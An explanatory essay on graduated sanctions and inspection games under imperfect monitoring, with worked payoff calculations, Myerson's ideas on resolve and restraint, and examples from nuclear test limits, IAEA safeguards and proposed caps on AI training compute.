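# Graduated sanctions under imperfect monitoring of compliance with agreed limits

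## Limits, breaches, alarms and sanctions: the basic terms

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and increase when offences are more serious or repeated. Rival states, competing firms and farmers who share a pasture can all use them to hold one another to an agreement. But the parties usually can't observe each other's conduct without error, a condition economists call imperfect monitoring. A party that expects a weak response may cheat, while a response that is too harsh or too hasty can destroy a sound agreement over a breach that never happened.

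A *limit* is a quantity the parties have agreed not to exceed. A *breach* is conduct that exceeds the limit, whether or not anyone notices. An *alarm* is a signal that a breach may have occurred, and it can be wrong. A *sanction* is a penalty imposed in response to an alarm or an established breach.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it was not always clear whether a test had breached the limit. Weapon designers could not predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two sides allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. Measurements of the other side's explosions from afar were also uncertain. American questions about Soviet compliance persisted until 1988, when American monitors took their own equipment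 to a test at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and Soviet monitors attended one in Nevada. The American data settled the questions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, is a newer candidate for a limit. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists reasons why outsiders could check such a total: the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, the work occupies large data centres, the quantity is measurable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced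 AI chips. Like the 150-kiloton limit, a cap on training compute, which researchers had proposed by 2023, would involve a number, conduct that may exceed it, and evidence that may mislead. For instance, a power meter fitted to a chip could report how much energy the chip used without revealing what it was computing.

### The compliance problem

Game theorists usually use the prisoner's dilemma to represent the temptation to break an agreement. Two parties, A and B, each choose whether to comply or cheat without knowing the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff first.

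| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the common payoffs, familiar from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. The units have no meaning outside the game. If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying, so the gain from cheating is 2. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by complying. Each party therefore does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end with 1 when both could have had 3. Taking turns to cheat would also leave them worse off than if both complied, because each would average only 2.5, halfway between 5 and 0.

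An *equilibrium*, short for Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cheating is an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the parties play once.

A given pair of rivals may not actually face a prisoner's dilemma. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes a different game, in which each country gets a payoff of 4 from mutual peace, 3 from attacking a peaceful neighbour, 2 from mutual war, and 0 from keeping the peace while the other attacks. Neither country wants to attack if it trusts the other, but war can still break out because each may fear that the other is nervous enough to strike first. Rivals in that position need reassurance more than penalties. Agreements are harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma, because a party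 wants to cheat even when it is certain that the other will comply.

### Repeated play and the discount factor

Governments usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a party that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. How much that loss matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the relationship will continue for another period, so a low δ may describe an impatient government or one that doubts the agreement will last.

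Suppose that B complies until A cheats and then cheats forever, a strategy with the name *grim trigger*, and suppose for the moment that B sees everything A does. Steady compliance brings A

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Cheating now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later period:

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Complying gives A at least as high a total payoff as cheating whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, A gets 30 from complying and 14 from cheating. At δ = 0.4, A gets 5 from complying and about 5.7 from cheating, so A cheats.

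In theory, cooperation breaks down when both parties know which round is the last. They have no future cooperation to lose in that round, so both cheat. Because they expect this, they have no reason to comply in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in long games of fixed length, people actually play much as they do in games without a fixed end, except in the final few rounds. An agreement's expiry date is therefore at least a reason for worry as it approaches.

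The economist Thomas Schelling had the main idea in 1956, before anyone had worked out the mathematics. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he observed that many agreements hold only because the parties value the future agreements they would lose by cheating. He added that parties with only one bargain to make can create a similar incentive by dividing it into consecutive parts.

All of this presumes that somebody will carry out the punishment. No court or police force stands above sovereign states, so a government has reason to fear a sanction only if it believes that others will want to impose it when the time comes. In *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, the potential offender asks whether people will punish misbehaviour, whether it is in their interest to do so, and "Do I care?" Game theorists address the same concern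 with a stricter notion, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires the strategies to remain best replies to each other after any history, including one in which somebody has cheated.

Grim trigger passes this test. Once both parties expect cheating forever, neither gains by complying alone. Tit for tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments by complying at first and then copying the other side's last move, often fails it. Imagine that both parties follow tit for tat and A cheats once. If B retaliates, the two fall into alternation and B collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If B lets the matter pass, it gets 3 in every period. At δ = 0.9 the first stream is worth about 26 and the second 30, so B would rather not retaliate, and A can do the same arithmetic beforehand. (The balance tips at δ = 2/3; a more impatient B would retaliate.)

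### Alarms and their errors

We now drop the assumption that B sees everything. Two numbers describe how well a monitoring system works. The *detection rate*, p, is the probability of an alarm when there is a breach. The *false alarm rate*, q, is the probability of an alarm when there is none.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | p (detected breach) | 1 − p (missed breach) |
| **No breach** | q (false alarm) | 1 − q (correct silence) |

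The *likelihood ratio*, p/q, is how many times more probable an alarm is under breach than under compliance. A monitor can have a high detection rate and still convey no information. If it raises an alarm in nine periods out of ten, whatever anyone does, it catches 90 per cent of breaches, but its likelihood ratio is 1. Monitors can usually raise p by reacting to fainter signals, but this also raises q.

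If p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, a ratio of 8, and a party breaches the limit in 20 periods out of 1,000, the monitor raises 16 alarms in those 20 periods and another 98 in the 980 periods of compliance. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a breach from 2 per cent to about 14 per cent, but it is still probably false. The breach rate also depends on the sanctions themselves. If they deter every breach, every alarm is false, but if the parties then stop responding to alarms, the sanctions no longer deter breaches.

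Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, routinely work with this kind of uncertainty. In its glossary, the IAEA gives the example of an inspection that checks fresh fuel with a 50 per cent probability of detecting gross defects. It also cautions that an anomaly in its seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. People break seals by accident or in emergencies, and stray traces from a sampling kit can contaminate a swipe and give a false result.

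Three quite different events can lie behind an alarm:

- An *honest mistake* is a real breach that nobody intended, such as a bomb that explodes with more force than its designers predicted.
- A *measurement error* is a fault in the observation. It can produce an alarm when the party has complied, and it can also hide a breach.
- *Deliberate cheating* is a breach by choice, and it usually comes with efforts to push p down. The IAEA lists falsified records, tampering with surveillance equipment, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another facility for the duration of an inspection.

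An allowance for small overruns, like the one for nuclear tests, deals with honest mistakes, and better instruments deal with measurement error, as they did at Semipalatinsk. Sanctions are for deliberate cheating. But the other side often cannot tell at the time which of these has happened, and a cheat has good reason to claim a mistake.

Even rare errors can do great damage when the response is mechanical. Suppose two parties both play tit for tat, and one occasionally makes the wrong move by accident. Each accident sets off a chain of retaliation that lasts until another accident breaks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average payoff in a long game approaches that of two players who choose at random, however small the chance of error. With the payoff values used here, that is 2.25 each, compared with 3 without errors.

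### Graduated sanctions and the alternatives

A schedule of graduated sanctions might begin with a private query or a formal warning, go on to a modest loss of benefits, and end in measures that harm the violator more than any breach could benefit it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the term familiar through her studies of communities that manage shared resources such as irrigation systems. *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2018), describes something close to it in deterrence theory: a continuous range of responses to finely graded conditions, so that better behaviour by an adversary brings a proportionally better response. Myerson favours this partly because no finite form of words captures exactly what one side wants from the other, and an adversary may satisfy the letter of a single sharp condition in a way that does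 just as much harm.

Penalties can increase with the size of a breach, the number of earlier breaches, or both. Gradual tit for tat, a variant of the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, bases its penalties only on the number. It answers the first offence with one round of cheating, the second with two and the third with three, and after each spell of punishment it complies for two rounds to let cooperation resume. A schedule based only on the size of each offence would treat small breaches too lightly when they add up to a large one, so small breaches also need to be counted together. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes enough material for a possible bomb in one action (8 kilograms in the case of plutonium), from protracted diversion, in which it takes the same quantity in small amounts.

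The simplest alternative is a single fixed penalty for any breach. It is easy to announce and leaves little to haggle over. But a party that has decided to exceed a cap by 1 per cent then faces no extra penalty for exceeding it tenfold, so the penalty provides no *marginal deterrence*, the incentive for a party that will cheat anyway to cheat less. A fixed penalty severe enough for the worst breach is also far too heavy for a slight one, and the other parties may be reluctant to impose it.

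Permanent breakdown, the threat in grim trigger, is the other extreme. If monitoring were perfect, it would deter any party with δ above 1/2 and would never have to be carried out. With false alarms, it eventually ends cooperation even if neither party cheats. If q is 0.1 and only one party is monitored, the first false alarm arrives after ten periods on average. If both are monitored and their alarms are independent, it arrives after a little more than five. From then on, each party gets 1 per period instead of 3.

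Graduated sanctions reduce that loss, but a determined cheat may accept a light first penalty and breach the limit anyway, particularly if the penalty is smaller than the gain of 2. A schedule that reserves its heavy measures for the third or fourth offence is also little use if the first offence decides the contest.

Anyone designing sanctions for an agreed limit must therefore decide whether to punish on uncertain evidence, how severely, and when. Waiting for proof leaves well-hidden breaches unpunished, while acting on alarms sometimes harms compliant parties. The right severity depends on the gain from cheating, on p and q, and on what the punishers are willing to bear. On timing, the IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished weapon components takes roughly seven to ten days, and that starting from low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. A two-month inquiry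 may be acceptable if the missing material is low-enriched uranium, but if it is plutonium metal, the components could be ready long before the inquiry ends.

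## What makes a threat deter: Myerson on resolve and restraint

Roger Myerson's account of deterrence starts from the premise that people who expect the same punishment whatever they do have no reason to behave well. In his 2018 note, the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to a difference in probabilities: the probability that a government will carry out the threat against an adversary who provokes it, minus the probability that it will do so against one who doesn't. A government that is sure to retaliate when attacked therefore deters nobody if it is equally sure to strike a neighbour that leaves it alone.

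Myerson calls this dependence of one side's response on the other side's conduct *conditionality*. He credits Thomas Schelling's work as the basis of every idea in the note, and Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the harm a coercer threatens must be "avoidable by accommodation". A threat therefore needs an accompanying promise. The adversary must believe in both the coercer's *resolve*, its readiness to punish when provoked, and its *restraint*, its readiness to hold back when the other side complies.

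Myerson (2008), in *The Power of Restraint in Strategies of Conflict and Peace*, a talk he gave in Jerusalem, explains why restraint matters by showing that two familiar lessons of history contradict each other. One lesson is never to appease a militant adversary, because concessions feed its ambitions. The other is to stay armed and ready to fight. But an armed nation wants its adversary to appease it, so if both sides have learned both lessons, neither can ever give way. They can escape this deadlock only if each believes that a concession will settle the matter. If a government expects that accepting a cap of 1,000 warheads under threat will be followed by the same threat next year over a cap of 800, it may prefer to fight now.

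Sometimes restraint alone can deter an adversary. The adversary may be planning a hostile act only because it thinks it must punish an earlier act against it to keep its own power to deter. Myerson argues that a credible promise of better conduct could then remove the motive without any threat.

### The same argument with false alarms

Myerson's note contains no model of monitoring errors, so the formula and the numbers below extend his argument and are not his. Suppose that B imposes a penalty L on A whenever an alarm sounds, and never otherwise. If A breaches the limit, it gains g and expects to lose pL, where p is the detection rate. If A complies, it still expects to lose qL, because false alarms occur at the rate q. A does at least as well by complying when

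(p − q)L ≥ g, or equivalently L ≥ g/(p − q).

The difference p − q corresponds to Myerson's subtraction. It also sets a minimum standard for monitoring. If the heaviest penalty B can impose is 5 and the gain from a breach is 2, then p − q must be at least 0.4 for the threat to deter, however determined B is.

In attacks on computer networks, p and q can be close together because a victim may know that it was attacked without knowing by whom. NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) treats this attribution problem as the field's chief strategic complication, and quotes the former US deputy defence secretary William Lynn's remark that a missile, unlike most computer viruses, "comes with a return address". Suppose a victim notices every attack but has two suspects and can only toss a coin to choose between them. It punishes one of them, once, even if both attacked. A suspect that attacks then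 has a 0.5 chance of being punished, so p is 0.5. A suspect that behaves well is punished half the time when the other attacks, so q is 0.05 if the other attacks in 10 per cent of periods, 0.2 at 40 per cent and 0.45 at 90 per cent.

With g = 2 and p = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| False alarm rate q | Likelihood ratio p/q | Smallest penalty L that deters | Expected loss qL of a compliant party |
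|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 1.33 |
| 0.45 | 1.1 | 40 | 18 |

The needed penalty rises ninefold from the top row to the bottom, and the burden on a compliant party rises about eightyfold, because it faces penalties that are both heavier and more frequent. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, each party got 3 a period under a working agreement and 1 without one, so the agreement was worth 2. A compliant party keeps a third of that benefit in the middle row, but in the bottom row it would be far better off without an agreement.

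At the smallest penalty that deters, a little algebra gives

qL = g/(p/q − 1),

so the expected loss of a compliant party depends on the gain from cheating and the likelihood ratio, and on nothing else. More sensitive equipment doesn't necessarily help. If engineers double both rates, from 0.25 and 0.025 to 0.5 and 0.05, the needed penalty falls from 8.9 to 4.4, which may make it easier to impose. But the compliant party still expects to lose 0.22. With a gain of 2 and an agreement worth 2, the agreement is worth having only if an alarm is at least twice as probable under breach as under compliance. (All this concerns a single period, and leaves aside what punishment costs the punisher. False alarms do further damage when they interrupt cooperation over many periods.)

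So far B has followed the alarms faithfully. Real punishers may ignore an alarm, or punish without one. Let r be the probability that B punishes after an alarm and s the probability that it punishes when there has been none. The probability of punishment is then pr + (1 − p)s after a breach and qr + (1 − q)s after compliance, and the difference simplifies to

(p − q)(r − s).

The first factor measures how good the monitoring is, and the second measures how much the punisher's conduct depends on it. Perfect resolve is r = 1 and perfect restraint is s = 0. Because the factors multiply, even good monitoring doesn't deter violations if the punisher acts the same way whatever the monitoring shows.

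The formula also suggests that failures of restraint are worse than failures of resolve. Suppose two punishers rely on the monitor with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05. The hesitant one acts on only 60 per cent of alarms but never punishes without one. The trigger-happy one acts on every alarm and also punishes in 40 per cent of the periods without one. For both, r − s is 0.6 and the penalty needed to deter a breach is 7.4. But a compliant party expects to lose 0.22 to the hesitant punisher and 3.2 to the trigger-happy one, which is more than the agreement is worth. Myerson describes resolve and restraint as equally vital, but restraint matters more if a punisher can make up for occasional hesitation with a heavier penalty. If the penalty is already as heavy as it can be, hesitation destroys deterrence as surely as a lack of restraint does.

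### Why anyone would carry out the threat or keep the promise

Threats and promises are meant to influence the other side's choice, but once that choice has been made, carrying them out may only harm the party that made them. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces this problem and its solution to Schelling's 1960 book. A party can commit itself by putting a relationship at stake, because the same fear of losing future cooperation that keeps it from cheating can make it carry out its threats and promises.

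Myerson's example has two rounds. In lecture notes on the article, Myerson gives it in small numbers. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma with nearly the payoffs used above: 3 each if both players are friendly, 2 each if both are aggressive, and 5 for an aggressor against 0 for its friendly victim. The second round is a stag hunt, the same kind of game as the earlier example of two countries that would keep the peace if they trusted each other:

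| | B friendly | B aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A friendly** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A aggressive** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual friendship and mutual aggression are both equilibria. If the second round were another prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be friendly in it would not be credible, as in any known last round of that game. Because the second round is a stag hunt, both players can follow grim trigger and answer first-round aggression with aggression in the second. A player who is aggressive in the first round gains 5 − 3 = 2 but then loses 5 − 2 = 3 in the second, so aggression is worthwhile only if the player discounts the second round heavily. The article gives the threshold as a discount factor of 2/3.

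Neither player needs a taste for revenge here. After an act of aggression, each expects the other to be aggressive, which makes aggression the best reply, while friendship is the best reply after a friendly first round. The threat and the promise are both credible because the second round has two equilibria and the first round determines which one the players expect. Schelling used the term *focal point* for anything that draws people's expectations to one of several equilibria. Myerson's notes give the example of a retreating army that makes its stand at a river because it is the one line to which it can retreat without seeming likely to retreat further. An advancing army that pushes beyond the river may look insatiable. A number in a treaty might also serve as a focal point.

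This game can also be extended to include false alarms. Suppose the players can't see each other's first move, but both hear an alarm that sounds with probability p after aggression and q otherwise. If they hear it, they turn aggressive. With no discounting, friendship in the first round now requires 3(p − q) ≥ 2. A monitor with p = 0.8 and q = 0.1 just passes, since 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. A monitor with p = 0.5 fails even if it never gives a false alarm. The players can't fix this by announcing a heavier penalty, because the penalty is the difference between a good relationship and a bad one, which is 3 here. The alarm must also be public. If only B hears it, B turns aggressive while A stays friendly and expects the same from B, so A will mistake the punishment for an unprovoked attack.

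That last possibility is a serious danger in practice. Acemoglu (2023) analyses how misperception, or imperfect observation of an adversary's actions, can lead to conflict. It links this to spirals and cycles in a repeated security dilemma, where each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. Myerson makes the argument less formally in his Jerusalem talk, saying that one side's retaliation may look to the other like a new provocation that calls for retaliation in turn.

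Critics have long objected to how deterrence theory treats the punisher. According to Zagare (2023), in *Double Deterrence*, the classical theory assumes that players are rational when others deter them and irrational when they do the deterring. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". The two-round game answers this objection fairly well, since its players are rational throughout and punish because of what they expect next. But this requires a next round worth caring about, and there may not be one after the nuclear war that Brodie had in mind. Parties to a limit on weapons or output, who expect to deal with each other for decades, are much closer to Myerson's case.

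### Why restraint is harder for the strongest

Conflict is dangerous for a weak country, so others may doubt that it would fight except in defence of its most vital interests. Showing resolve is therefore harder for it than showing restraint. A strong country can control the damage in more kinds of conflict, which makes its threats believable. It also makes its promises of restraint suspect, because everyone can see that it could use force opportunistically at little risk. Myerson concludes that the most powerful country in the world has the hardest time persuading others of its restraint, and the most to gain from a reputation for obeying international rules on the use of force.

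Myerson's (2007) *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence*, a short, nontechnical introduction to game theory in international relations published by the US Army War College, applies this to American strategy. Its main conclusion is that a great power's use of force may fail or backfire without clear, internationally recognizable limits, so outside constraints on a country's forces can increase the influence it gets from them. In the extension above, such constraints reduce s, the probability of punishment without an alarm. They raise the deterrent value of each unit of military strength, provided they don't also prevent the country from acting when it should.

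In the Jerusalem talk, Myerson gave the contemporary example of American leaders who had declared that they would pursue terrorism into any nation but did not let anyone else judge the limits of the pursuit. He argued that this could raise fears of further interventions, increase demand for militant anti-American leaders abroad, and so make the United States less secure. The mechanism is plausible, but he offered it as an application of the theory and did not test it against evidence.

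Myerson recommends that a strong party prove its restraint by accepting clear limits on its own actions that others can verify. Talking about its values can't prove restraint, since aggressors talk about theirs too. Small demonstrations can also help. For example, a series of modest rewards for an adversary's first steps makes the promise of larger rewards easier to believe. Myerson points to Gandhi, who took great care when demonstrating against an unjust law to show that he was willing to obey the government in other matters.

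### Who judges, and by what rule

A punisher's reputation depends on how others judge whether it has kept its word. For deterrence, the adversary's judgment is the one that matters. But a government can't expect an adversary to admit publicly that a punishment was fair, and it would be unwise to let a hostile country decide its international standing. Allies are a possible audience, since they too have a stake in whether the punisher is reliable. Myerson puts most weight on independent or neutral countries, which the punisher doesn't control and which aren't fundamentally hostile to it. They can criticize a response that goes too far and confirm when one doesn't. He acknowledges that their public judgments are useful only if they broadly agree with what the adversary privately understands.

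Neutral judges are even more valuable when alarms are noisy. Myerson notes that adversaries may suspect a government of making false claims about conditions to justify the response it prefers. If B alone reads the instruments, it can report an alarm whenever it wants to punish A, or overlook one when punishing A would hurt B too. An independent reader of the same instruments makes both harder and makes the alarm public, as the two-round game required.

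Myerson's two texts differ on how precisely to state the rule that the judges should apply. In the 2009 article he argues that adversaries must understand a deterrent strategy in detail, because a government whose terms are vague will be tempted to deny, in any specific case, that it owes a burdensome punishment or reward. In the 2018 note he warns against trying to write the conditions down exactly, because an adversary may find a way round the wording. For instance, an adversary facing a ban on "missile launchers" may build something that launches missiles under another name.

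His first remedy is the finely graded response described in the previous section. Grading also helps when measurements are uncertain. With a single threshold, a one-kiloton error in a bomb's estimated yield can determine whether the full penalty applies or none does, while under a graded schedule it changes the penalty only slightly. But someone must still decide what to measure and how to count it, and a rival can exploit those definitions too. In general, Myerson prefers to state the conditions as principles and rely on a sympathetic audience to interpret them.

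The two texts are compatible if the adversary needs to predict the judgment rather than the wording. People can often predict how a sensible referee will apply a short rule more easily than they can understand a long one. If there is no such referee, or the adversary can't predict its decisions, general principles are just vague terms, and the 2009 warning applies. For a numerical limit, it seems sensible to state the number exactly and let judges decide the questions it doesn't settle, such as whether two activities count as one.

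The article's example from Thucydides shows how disagreement about the rule can lead to conflict. Athens could have held its empire together with a reputation for subjugating every island in the Aegean, or only those that Ionians had settled. The people of Melos, who were Dorians, argued for the narrower rule. The Athenians feared that the other islands would assume the broader rule and revolt if Melos stayed free, so they destroyed Melos, at considerable expense to themselves.

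Voters are the final judges of a democratic government, and Myerson thinks they undervalue restraint. They readily see that a leader must be willing to make sacrifices to punish an aggressor, but a leader who tries to assure adversaries that good behaviour will bring a good response may look weak to them. Myerson suggests that because voters trust the leaders they elected, they overlook how little foreigners trust those leaders. In the Jerusalem talk he adds that citizens tend to think the justice and moderation of their country's aims are obvious to everyone. He gives no survey evidence for these claims. If he is right, a leader who faces an alarm that may be false has a domestic reason to punish first and inquire later. He does allow that a well-informed electorate could make commitments more durable than an autocrat's, because a new government answers to the same voters as the old one.

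### The case for deliberate ambiguity

Myerson wants the adversary to be as sure as possible about how punishment depends on its conduct. The time and place of a military strike may have to be a surprise, but the size of the penalty shouldn't be. Many strategists have thought that some uncertainty helps, including Schelling, whose work Myerson builds on.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) discusses "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government cannot easily persuade a rival that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor provocation. But it can take steps that raise the risk of a war nobody chose, and that threat is smaller and easier to believe. Suppose the rival would lose 500 in such a war. If a provocation raises the probability of war from zero to 1 per cent, the rival's expected loss is 5, which is more than enough to outweigh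 a gain of 2 from the provocation.

Even so, the threat deters only if provocation itself raises the risk substantially. If general tension puts the probability of war at 0.8 per cent when the rival behaves well, and provocation raises it to 1 per cent, provocation adds only 1 to the rival's expected loss and deterrence fails. The rival also bears an expected loss of 4 even when it behaves well. When Schelling's threat works, it satisfies Myerson's principle because the way the risk depends on conduct is clear, even though the outcome is uncertain. The threat is a substitute for graded penalties where the only penalty available is a catastrophe. Parties that can withhold trade, money or access in measured amounts have little need for it, and it puts the punisher at risk too.

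The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström have studied another kind of ambiguity. In their model, a weaker state can refuse arms inspections, so that a stronger one can't tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. Doubt alone may deter an attack, which gives the weaker state less need to build the weapons. This is an advantage, but the ambiguity is about what the weaker state has, not when it would retaliate. It also suits an agreed limit badly, because a party that hides its compliance looks like a violator, which brings p and q closer together for everyone who has to decide whether to punish it.

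A little uncertainty about a punisher's character can strengthen its resolve. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, took a game of fixed length in which no reputation for toughness could form under perfect information, and showed that reputation mattered once they added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If a rival thinks a government might like to punish, even a government that doesn't has a reason to punish early on and keep the rival guessing. This makes punishment after a provocation more likely, but the rival may also wonder whether it will be punished even if it behaves well.

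Myerson accepts that a government might want others to think it insensitive to the costs of war, which he calls "a kind of rational craziness", but he denies that this means being unpredictable. A government known to retaliate whatever the consequences is quite easy to predict. A government that hints at war without saying what would provoke it may frighten its own allies first, and Myerson expects them to look for protection elsewhere.

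The strongest practical argument for a vague limit may be that a rival who knows exactly where the line is will go right up to it. Vagueness might make a cautious rival keep its distance, but a bold one will test the limit, and the punisher must then decide whether to respond to an act it never clearly forbade. American troops in Cold War Europe addressed a similar problem in the opposite way, by making an attack very hard to mistake for anything else. They were too few to stop a large Soviet attack, but *Credible Commitments* explains that their presence meant the Soviet Union could attack only with a force so large that nobody could doubt its intentions.

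## Inspection games: how much cheating survives when inspectors miss some of it

The penalty formula in the previous section assumes somebody is always watching. Real inspectors have limited time and money, so they must choose when to look, and a party that wants to cheat will try to guess when they won't. Game theorists call this contest an *inspection game*.

The inspection game began as an arms control problem. In a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line under a production limit or tremors under a nuclear test ban. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, recast the problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler who knows how many inspections remain and sees each one.

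Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and a smuggler gains 1 from a successful breach and loses 1 from a detected one. If the inspector always inspects in the same period, the smuggler can safely act in the other. According to von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. A smuggler who acts in the first period then expects 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting is also worth 1/3, because with probability 1/3 the inspection has already been used and a breach is safe, and otherwise the smuggler stays honest and gets 0.

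### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating

A one-period game is enough to show how penalties affect cheating. Suppose A gains 2 from a breach that B misses and loses 6 from one that B catches. B loses 1 when it inspects and 10 when it misses a breach. An inspection catches a breach half the time, and there are no false alarms yet. The table lists A's expected payoff first.

| | B inspects | B does not inspect |
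|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **A breaches** | −2, −6 | 2, −10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If B always inspects, A complies and B wastes its money. If B then stops inspecting, A cheats and B has to start again. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

If B inspects with probability x, a breach is worth 2 − 4x to A, which is zero at x = 0.5. If A breaches with probability y, B expects to lose 1 + 5y by inspecting and 10y by not inspecting, and these are equal at y = 0.2. So B inspects half the time and A breaches a fifth of the time.

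If the penalty rises from 6 to 14, a breach under inspection is worth −6 to A, and B needs to inspect only a quarter of the time to keep A indifferent. But A still breaches with probability 0.2. The breach rate depends on the cost of an inspection, its chance of success and the damage from a missed breach, because these determine whether inspecting is worthwhile for B. The penalty changes none of them. If A breached any less often, B would stop inspecting and A could cheat freely.

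The change doesn't save B money overall, because its average cost stays at 2 per period. Before the change, B spent 0.5 on inspections and lost 1.5 through missed breaches. Afterwards it spends 0.25 and loses 1.75.

Cheaper or better inspections reduce cheating. If an inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1, the breach rate falls to 0.1. If it catches 80 per cent of breaches instead of 50, the breach rate falls to 0.125, and B also inspects less, about 31 per cent of the time. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived several such "paradoxes of information" for agreements that no third party enforces. In one, countries use a verification technology less often the better it is. A fall in inspections is therefore not necessarily a sign of neglect.

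The result about penalties holds only if B doesn't care how large the penalty is. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the inspector does care because the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a higher fine reduces dodging by making checks more profitable. A party to a treaty is more likely to lose by punishing. If each punishment lowers B's payoff by 4 in the example above, the breach rate rises from a fifth to a third. A heavier sanction can therefore increase cheating if it also hurts the punisher more.

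Munich also provides a rough test of the theory. Avenhaus reports that inspectors made checks about as often as they should under the model, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas in the model they cover all of it. He suggests that habitual dodgers recognized the inspectors and that the checks took too little account of when people travelled.

### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

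An inspector can announce how often it will inspect, but a party that has promised to comply can hardly announce that it will cheat a fifth of the time. Maschler (1966) built a solution on this asymmetry in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. If B publicly commits itself to inspect with probability 0.55, a breach is worth 2 − 4 × 0.55 = −0.2 to A, so A complies. B then loses 0.55 per period, all of it on inspections, instead of 2. Any probability above 0.5 would deter A. With the penalty of 14, any probability above 0.25 would be enough, so a heavier penalty does save B money once B can commit itself.

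B must keep inspecting A even though it expects to find no violation. Every inspection costs 1 and turns up nothing, so B will be tempted to skip a few. If A suspects this, the announcement is no longer credible and the parties return to the mixed equilibrium. Von Stengel describes the remedy as a "roulette wheel", a randomizing device whose odds the other side can verify. B also needs a secure budget and a right of access that A can't withdraw when the wheel selects an inspection.

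A fixed quota of inspections is a poor form of commitment. When von Stengel extends the announced schedule to many periods, the inspected party complies while inspections remain and cheats once they run out. He suggests that a treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of inspections and choose the dates with a public randomizing device, so that another inspection is always possible.

B must also know roughly what a breach is worth to A. If it is worth 3 rather than 2, B has to inspect more than two-thirds of the time, and a promise to inspect with probability 0.55 no longer deters A. A cautious inspector would leave a wider margin above the calculated minimum.

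### What one alarm proves

Suppose that B has done all this and now thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that A is in breach, perhaps because A may value a breach more than B assumed. Then a monitor with a detection rate of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 sounds an alarm. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) deals with this combination of noisy evidence and doubt about what the other side wants.

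Before the alarm, the odds of a breach were 2 to 98. The alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability of a breach to about 17 per cent, so the alarm is still probably false, as in the first section's example. If B had started from the 20 per cent breach rate of the mixed equilibrium, the same alarm would have raised the probability to 71 per cent. Two governments can therefore see the same alarm, agree on the instrument's error rates and still disagree about whether A cheated, though further independent alarms would narrow the gap.

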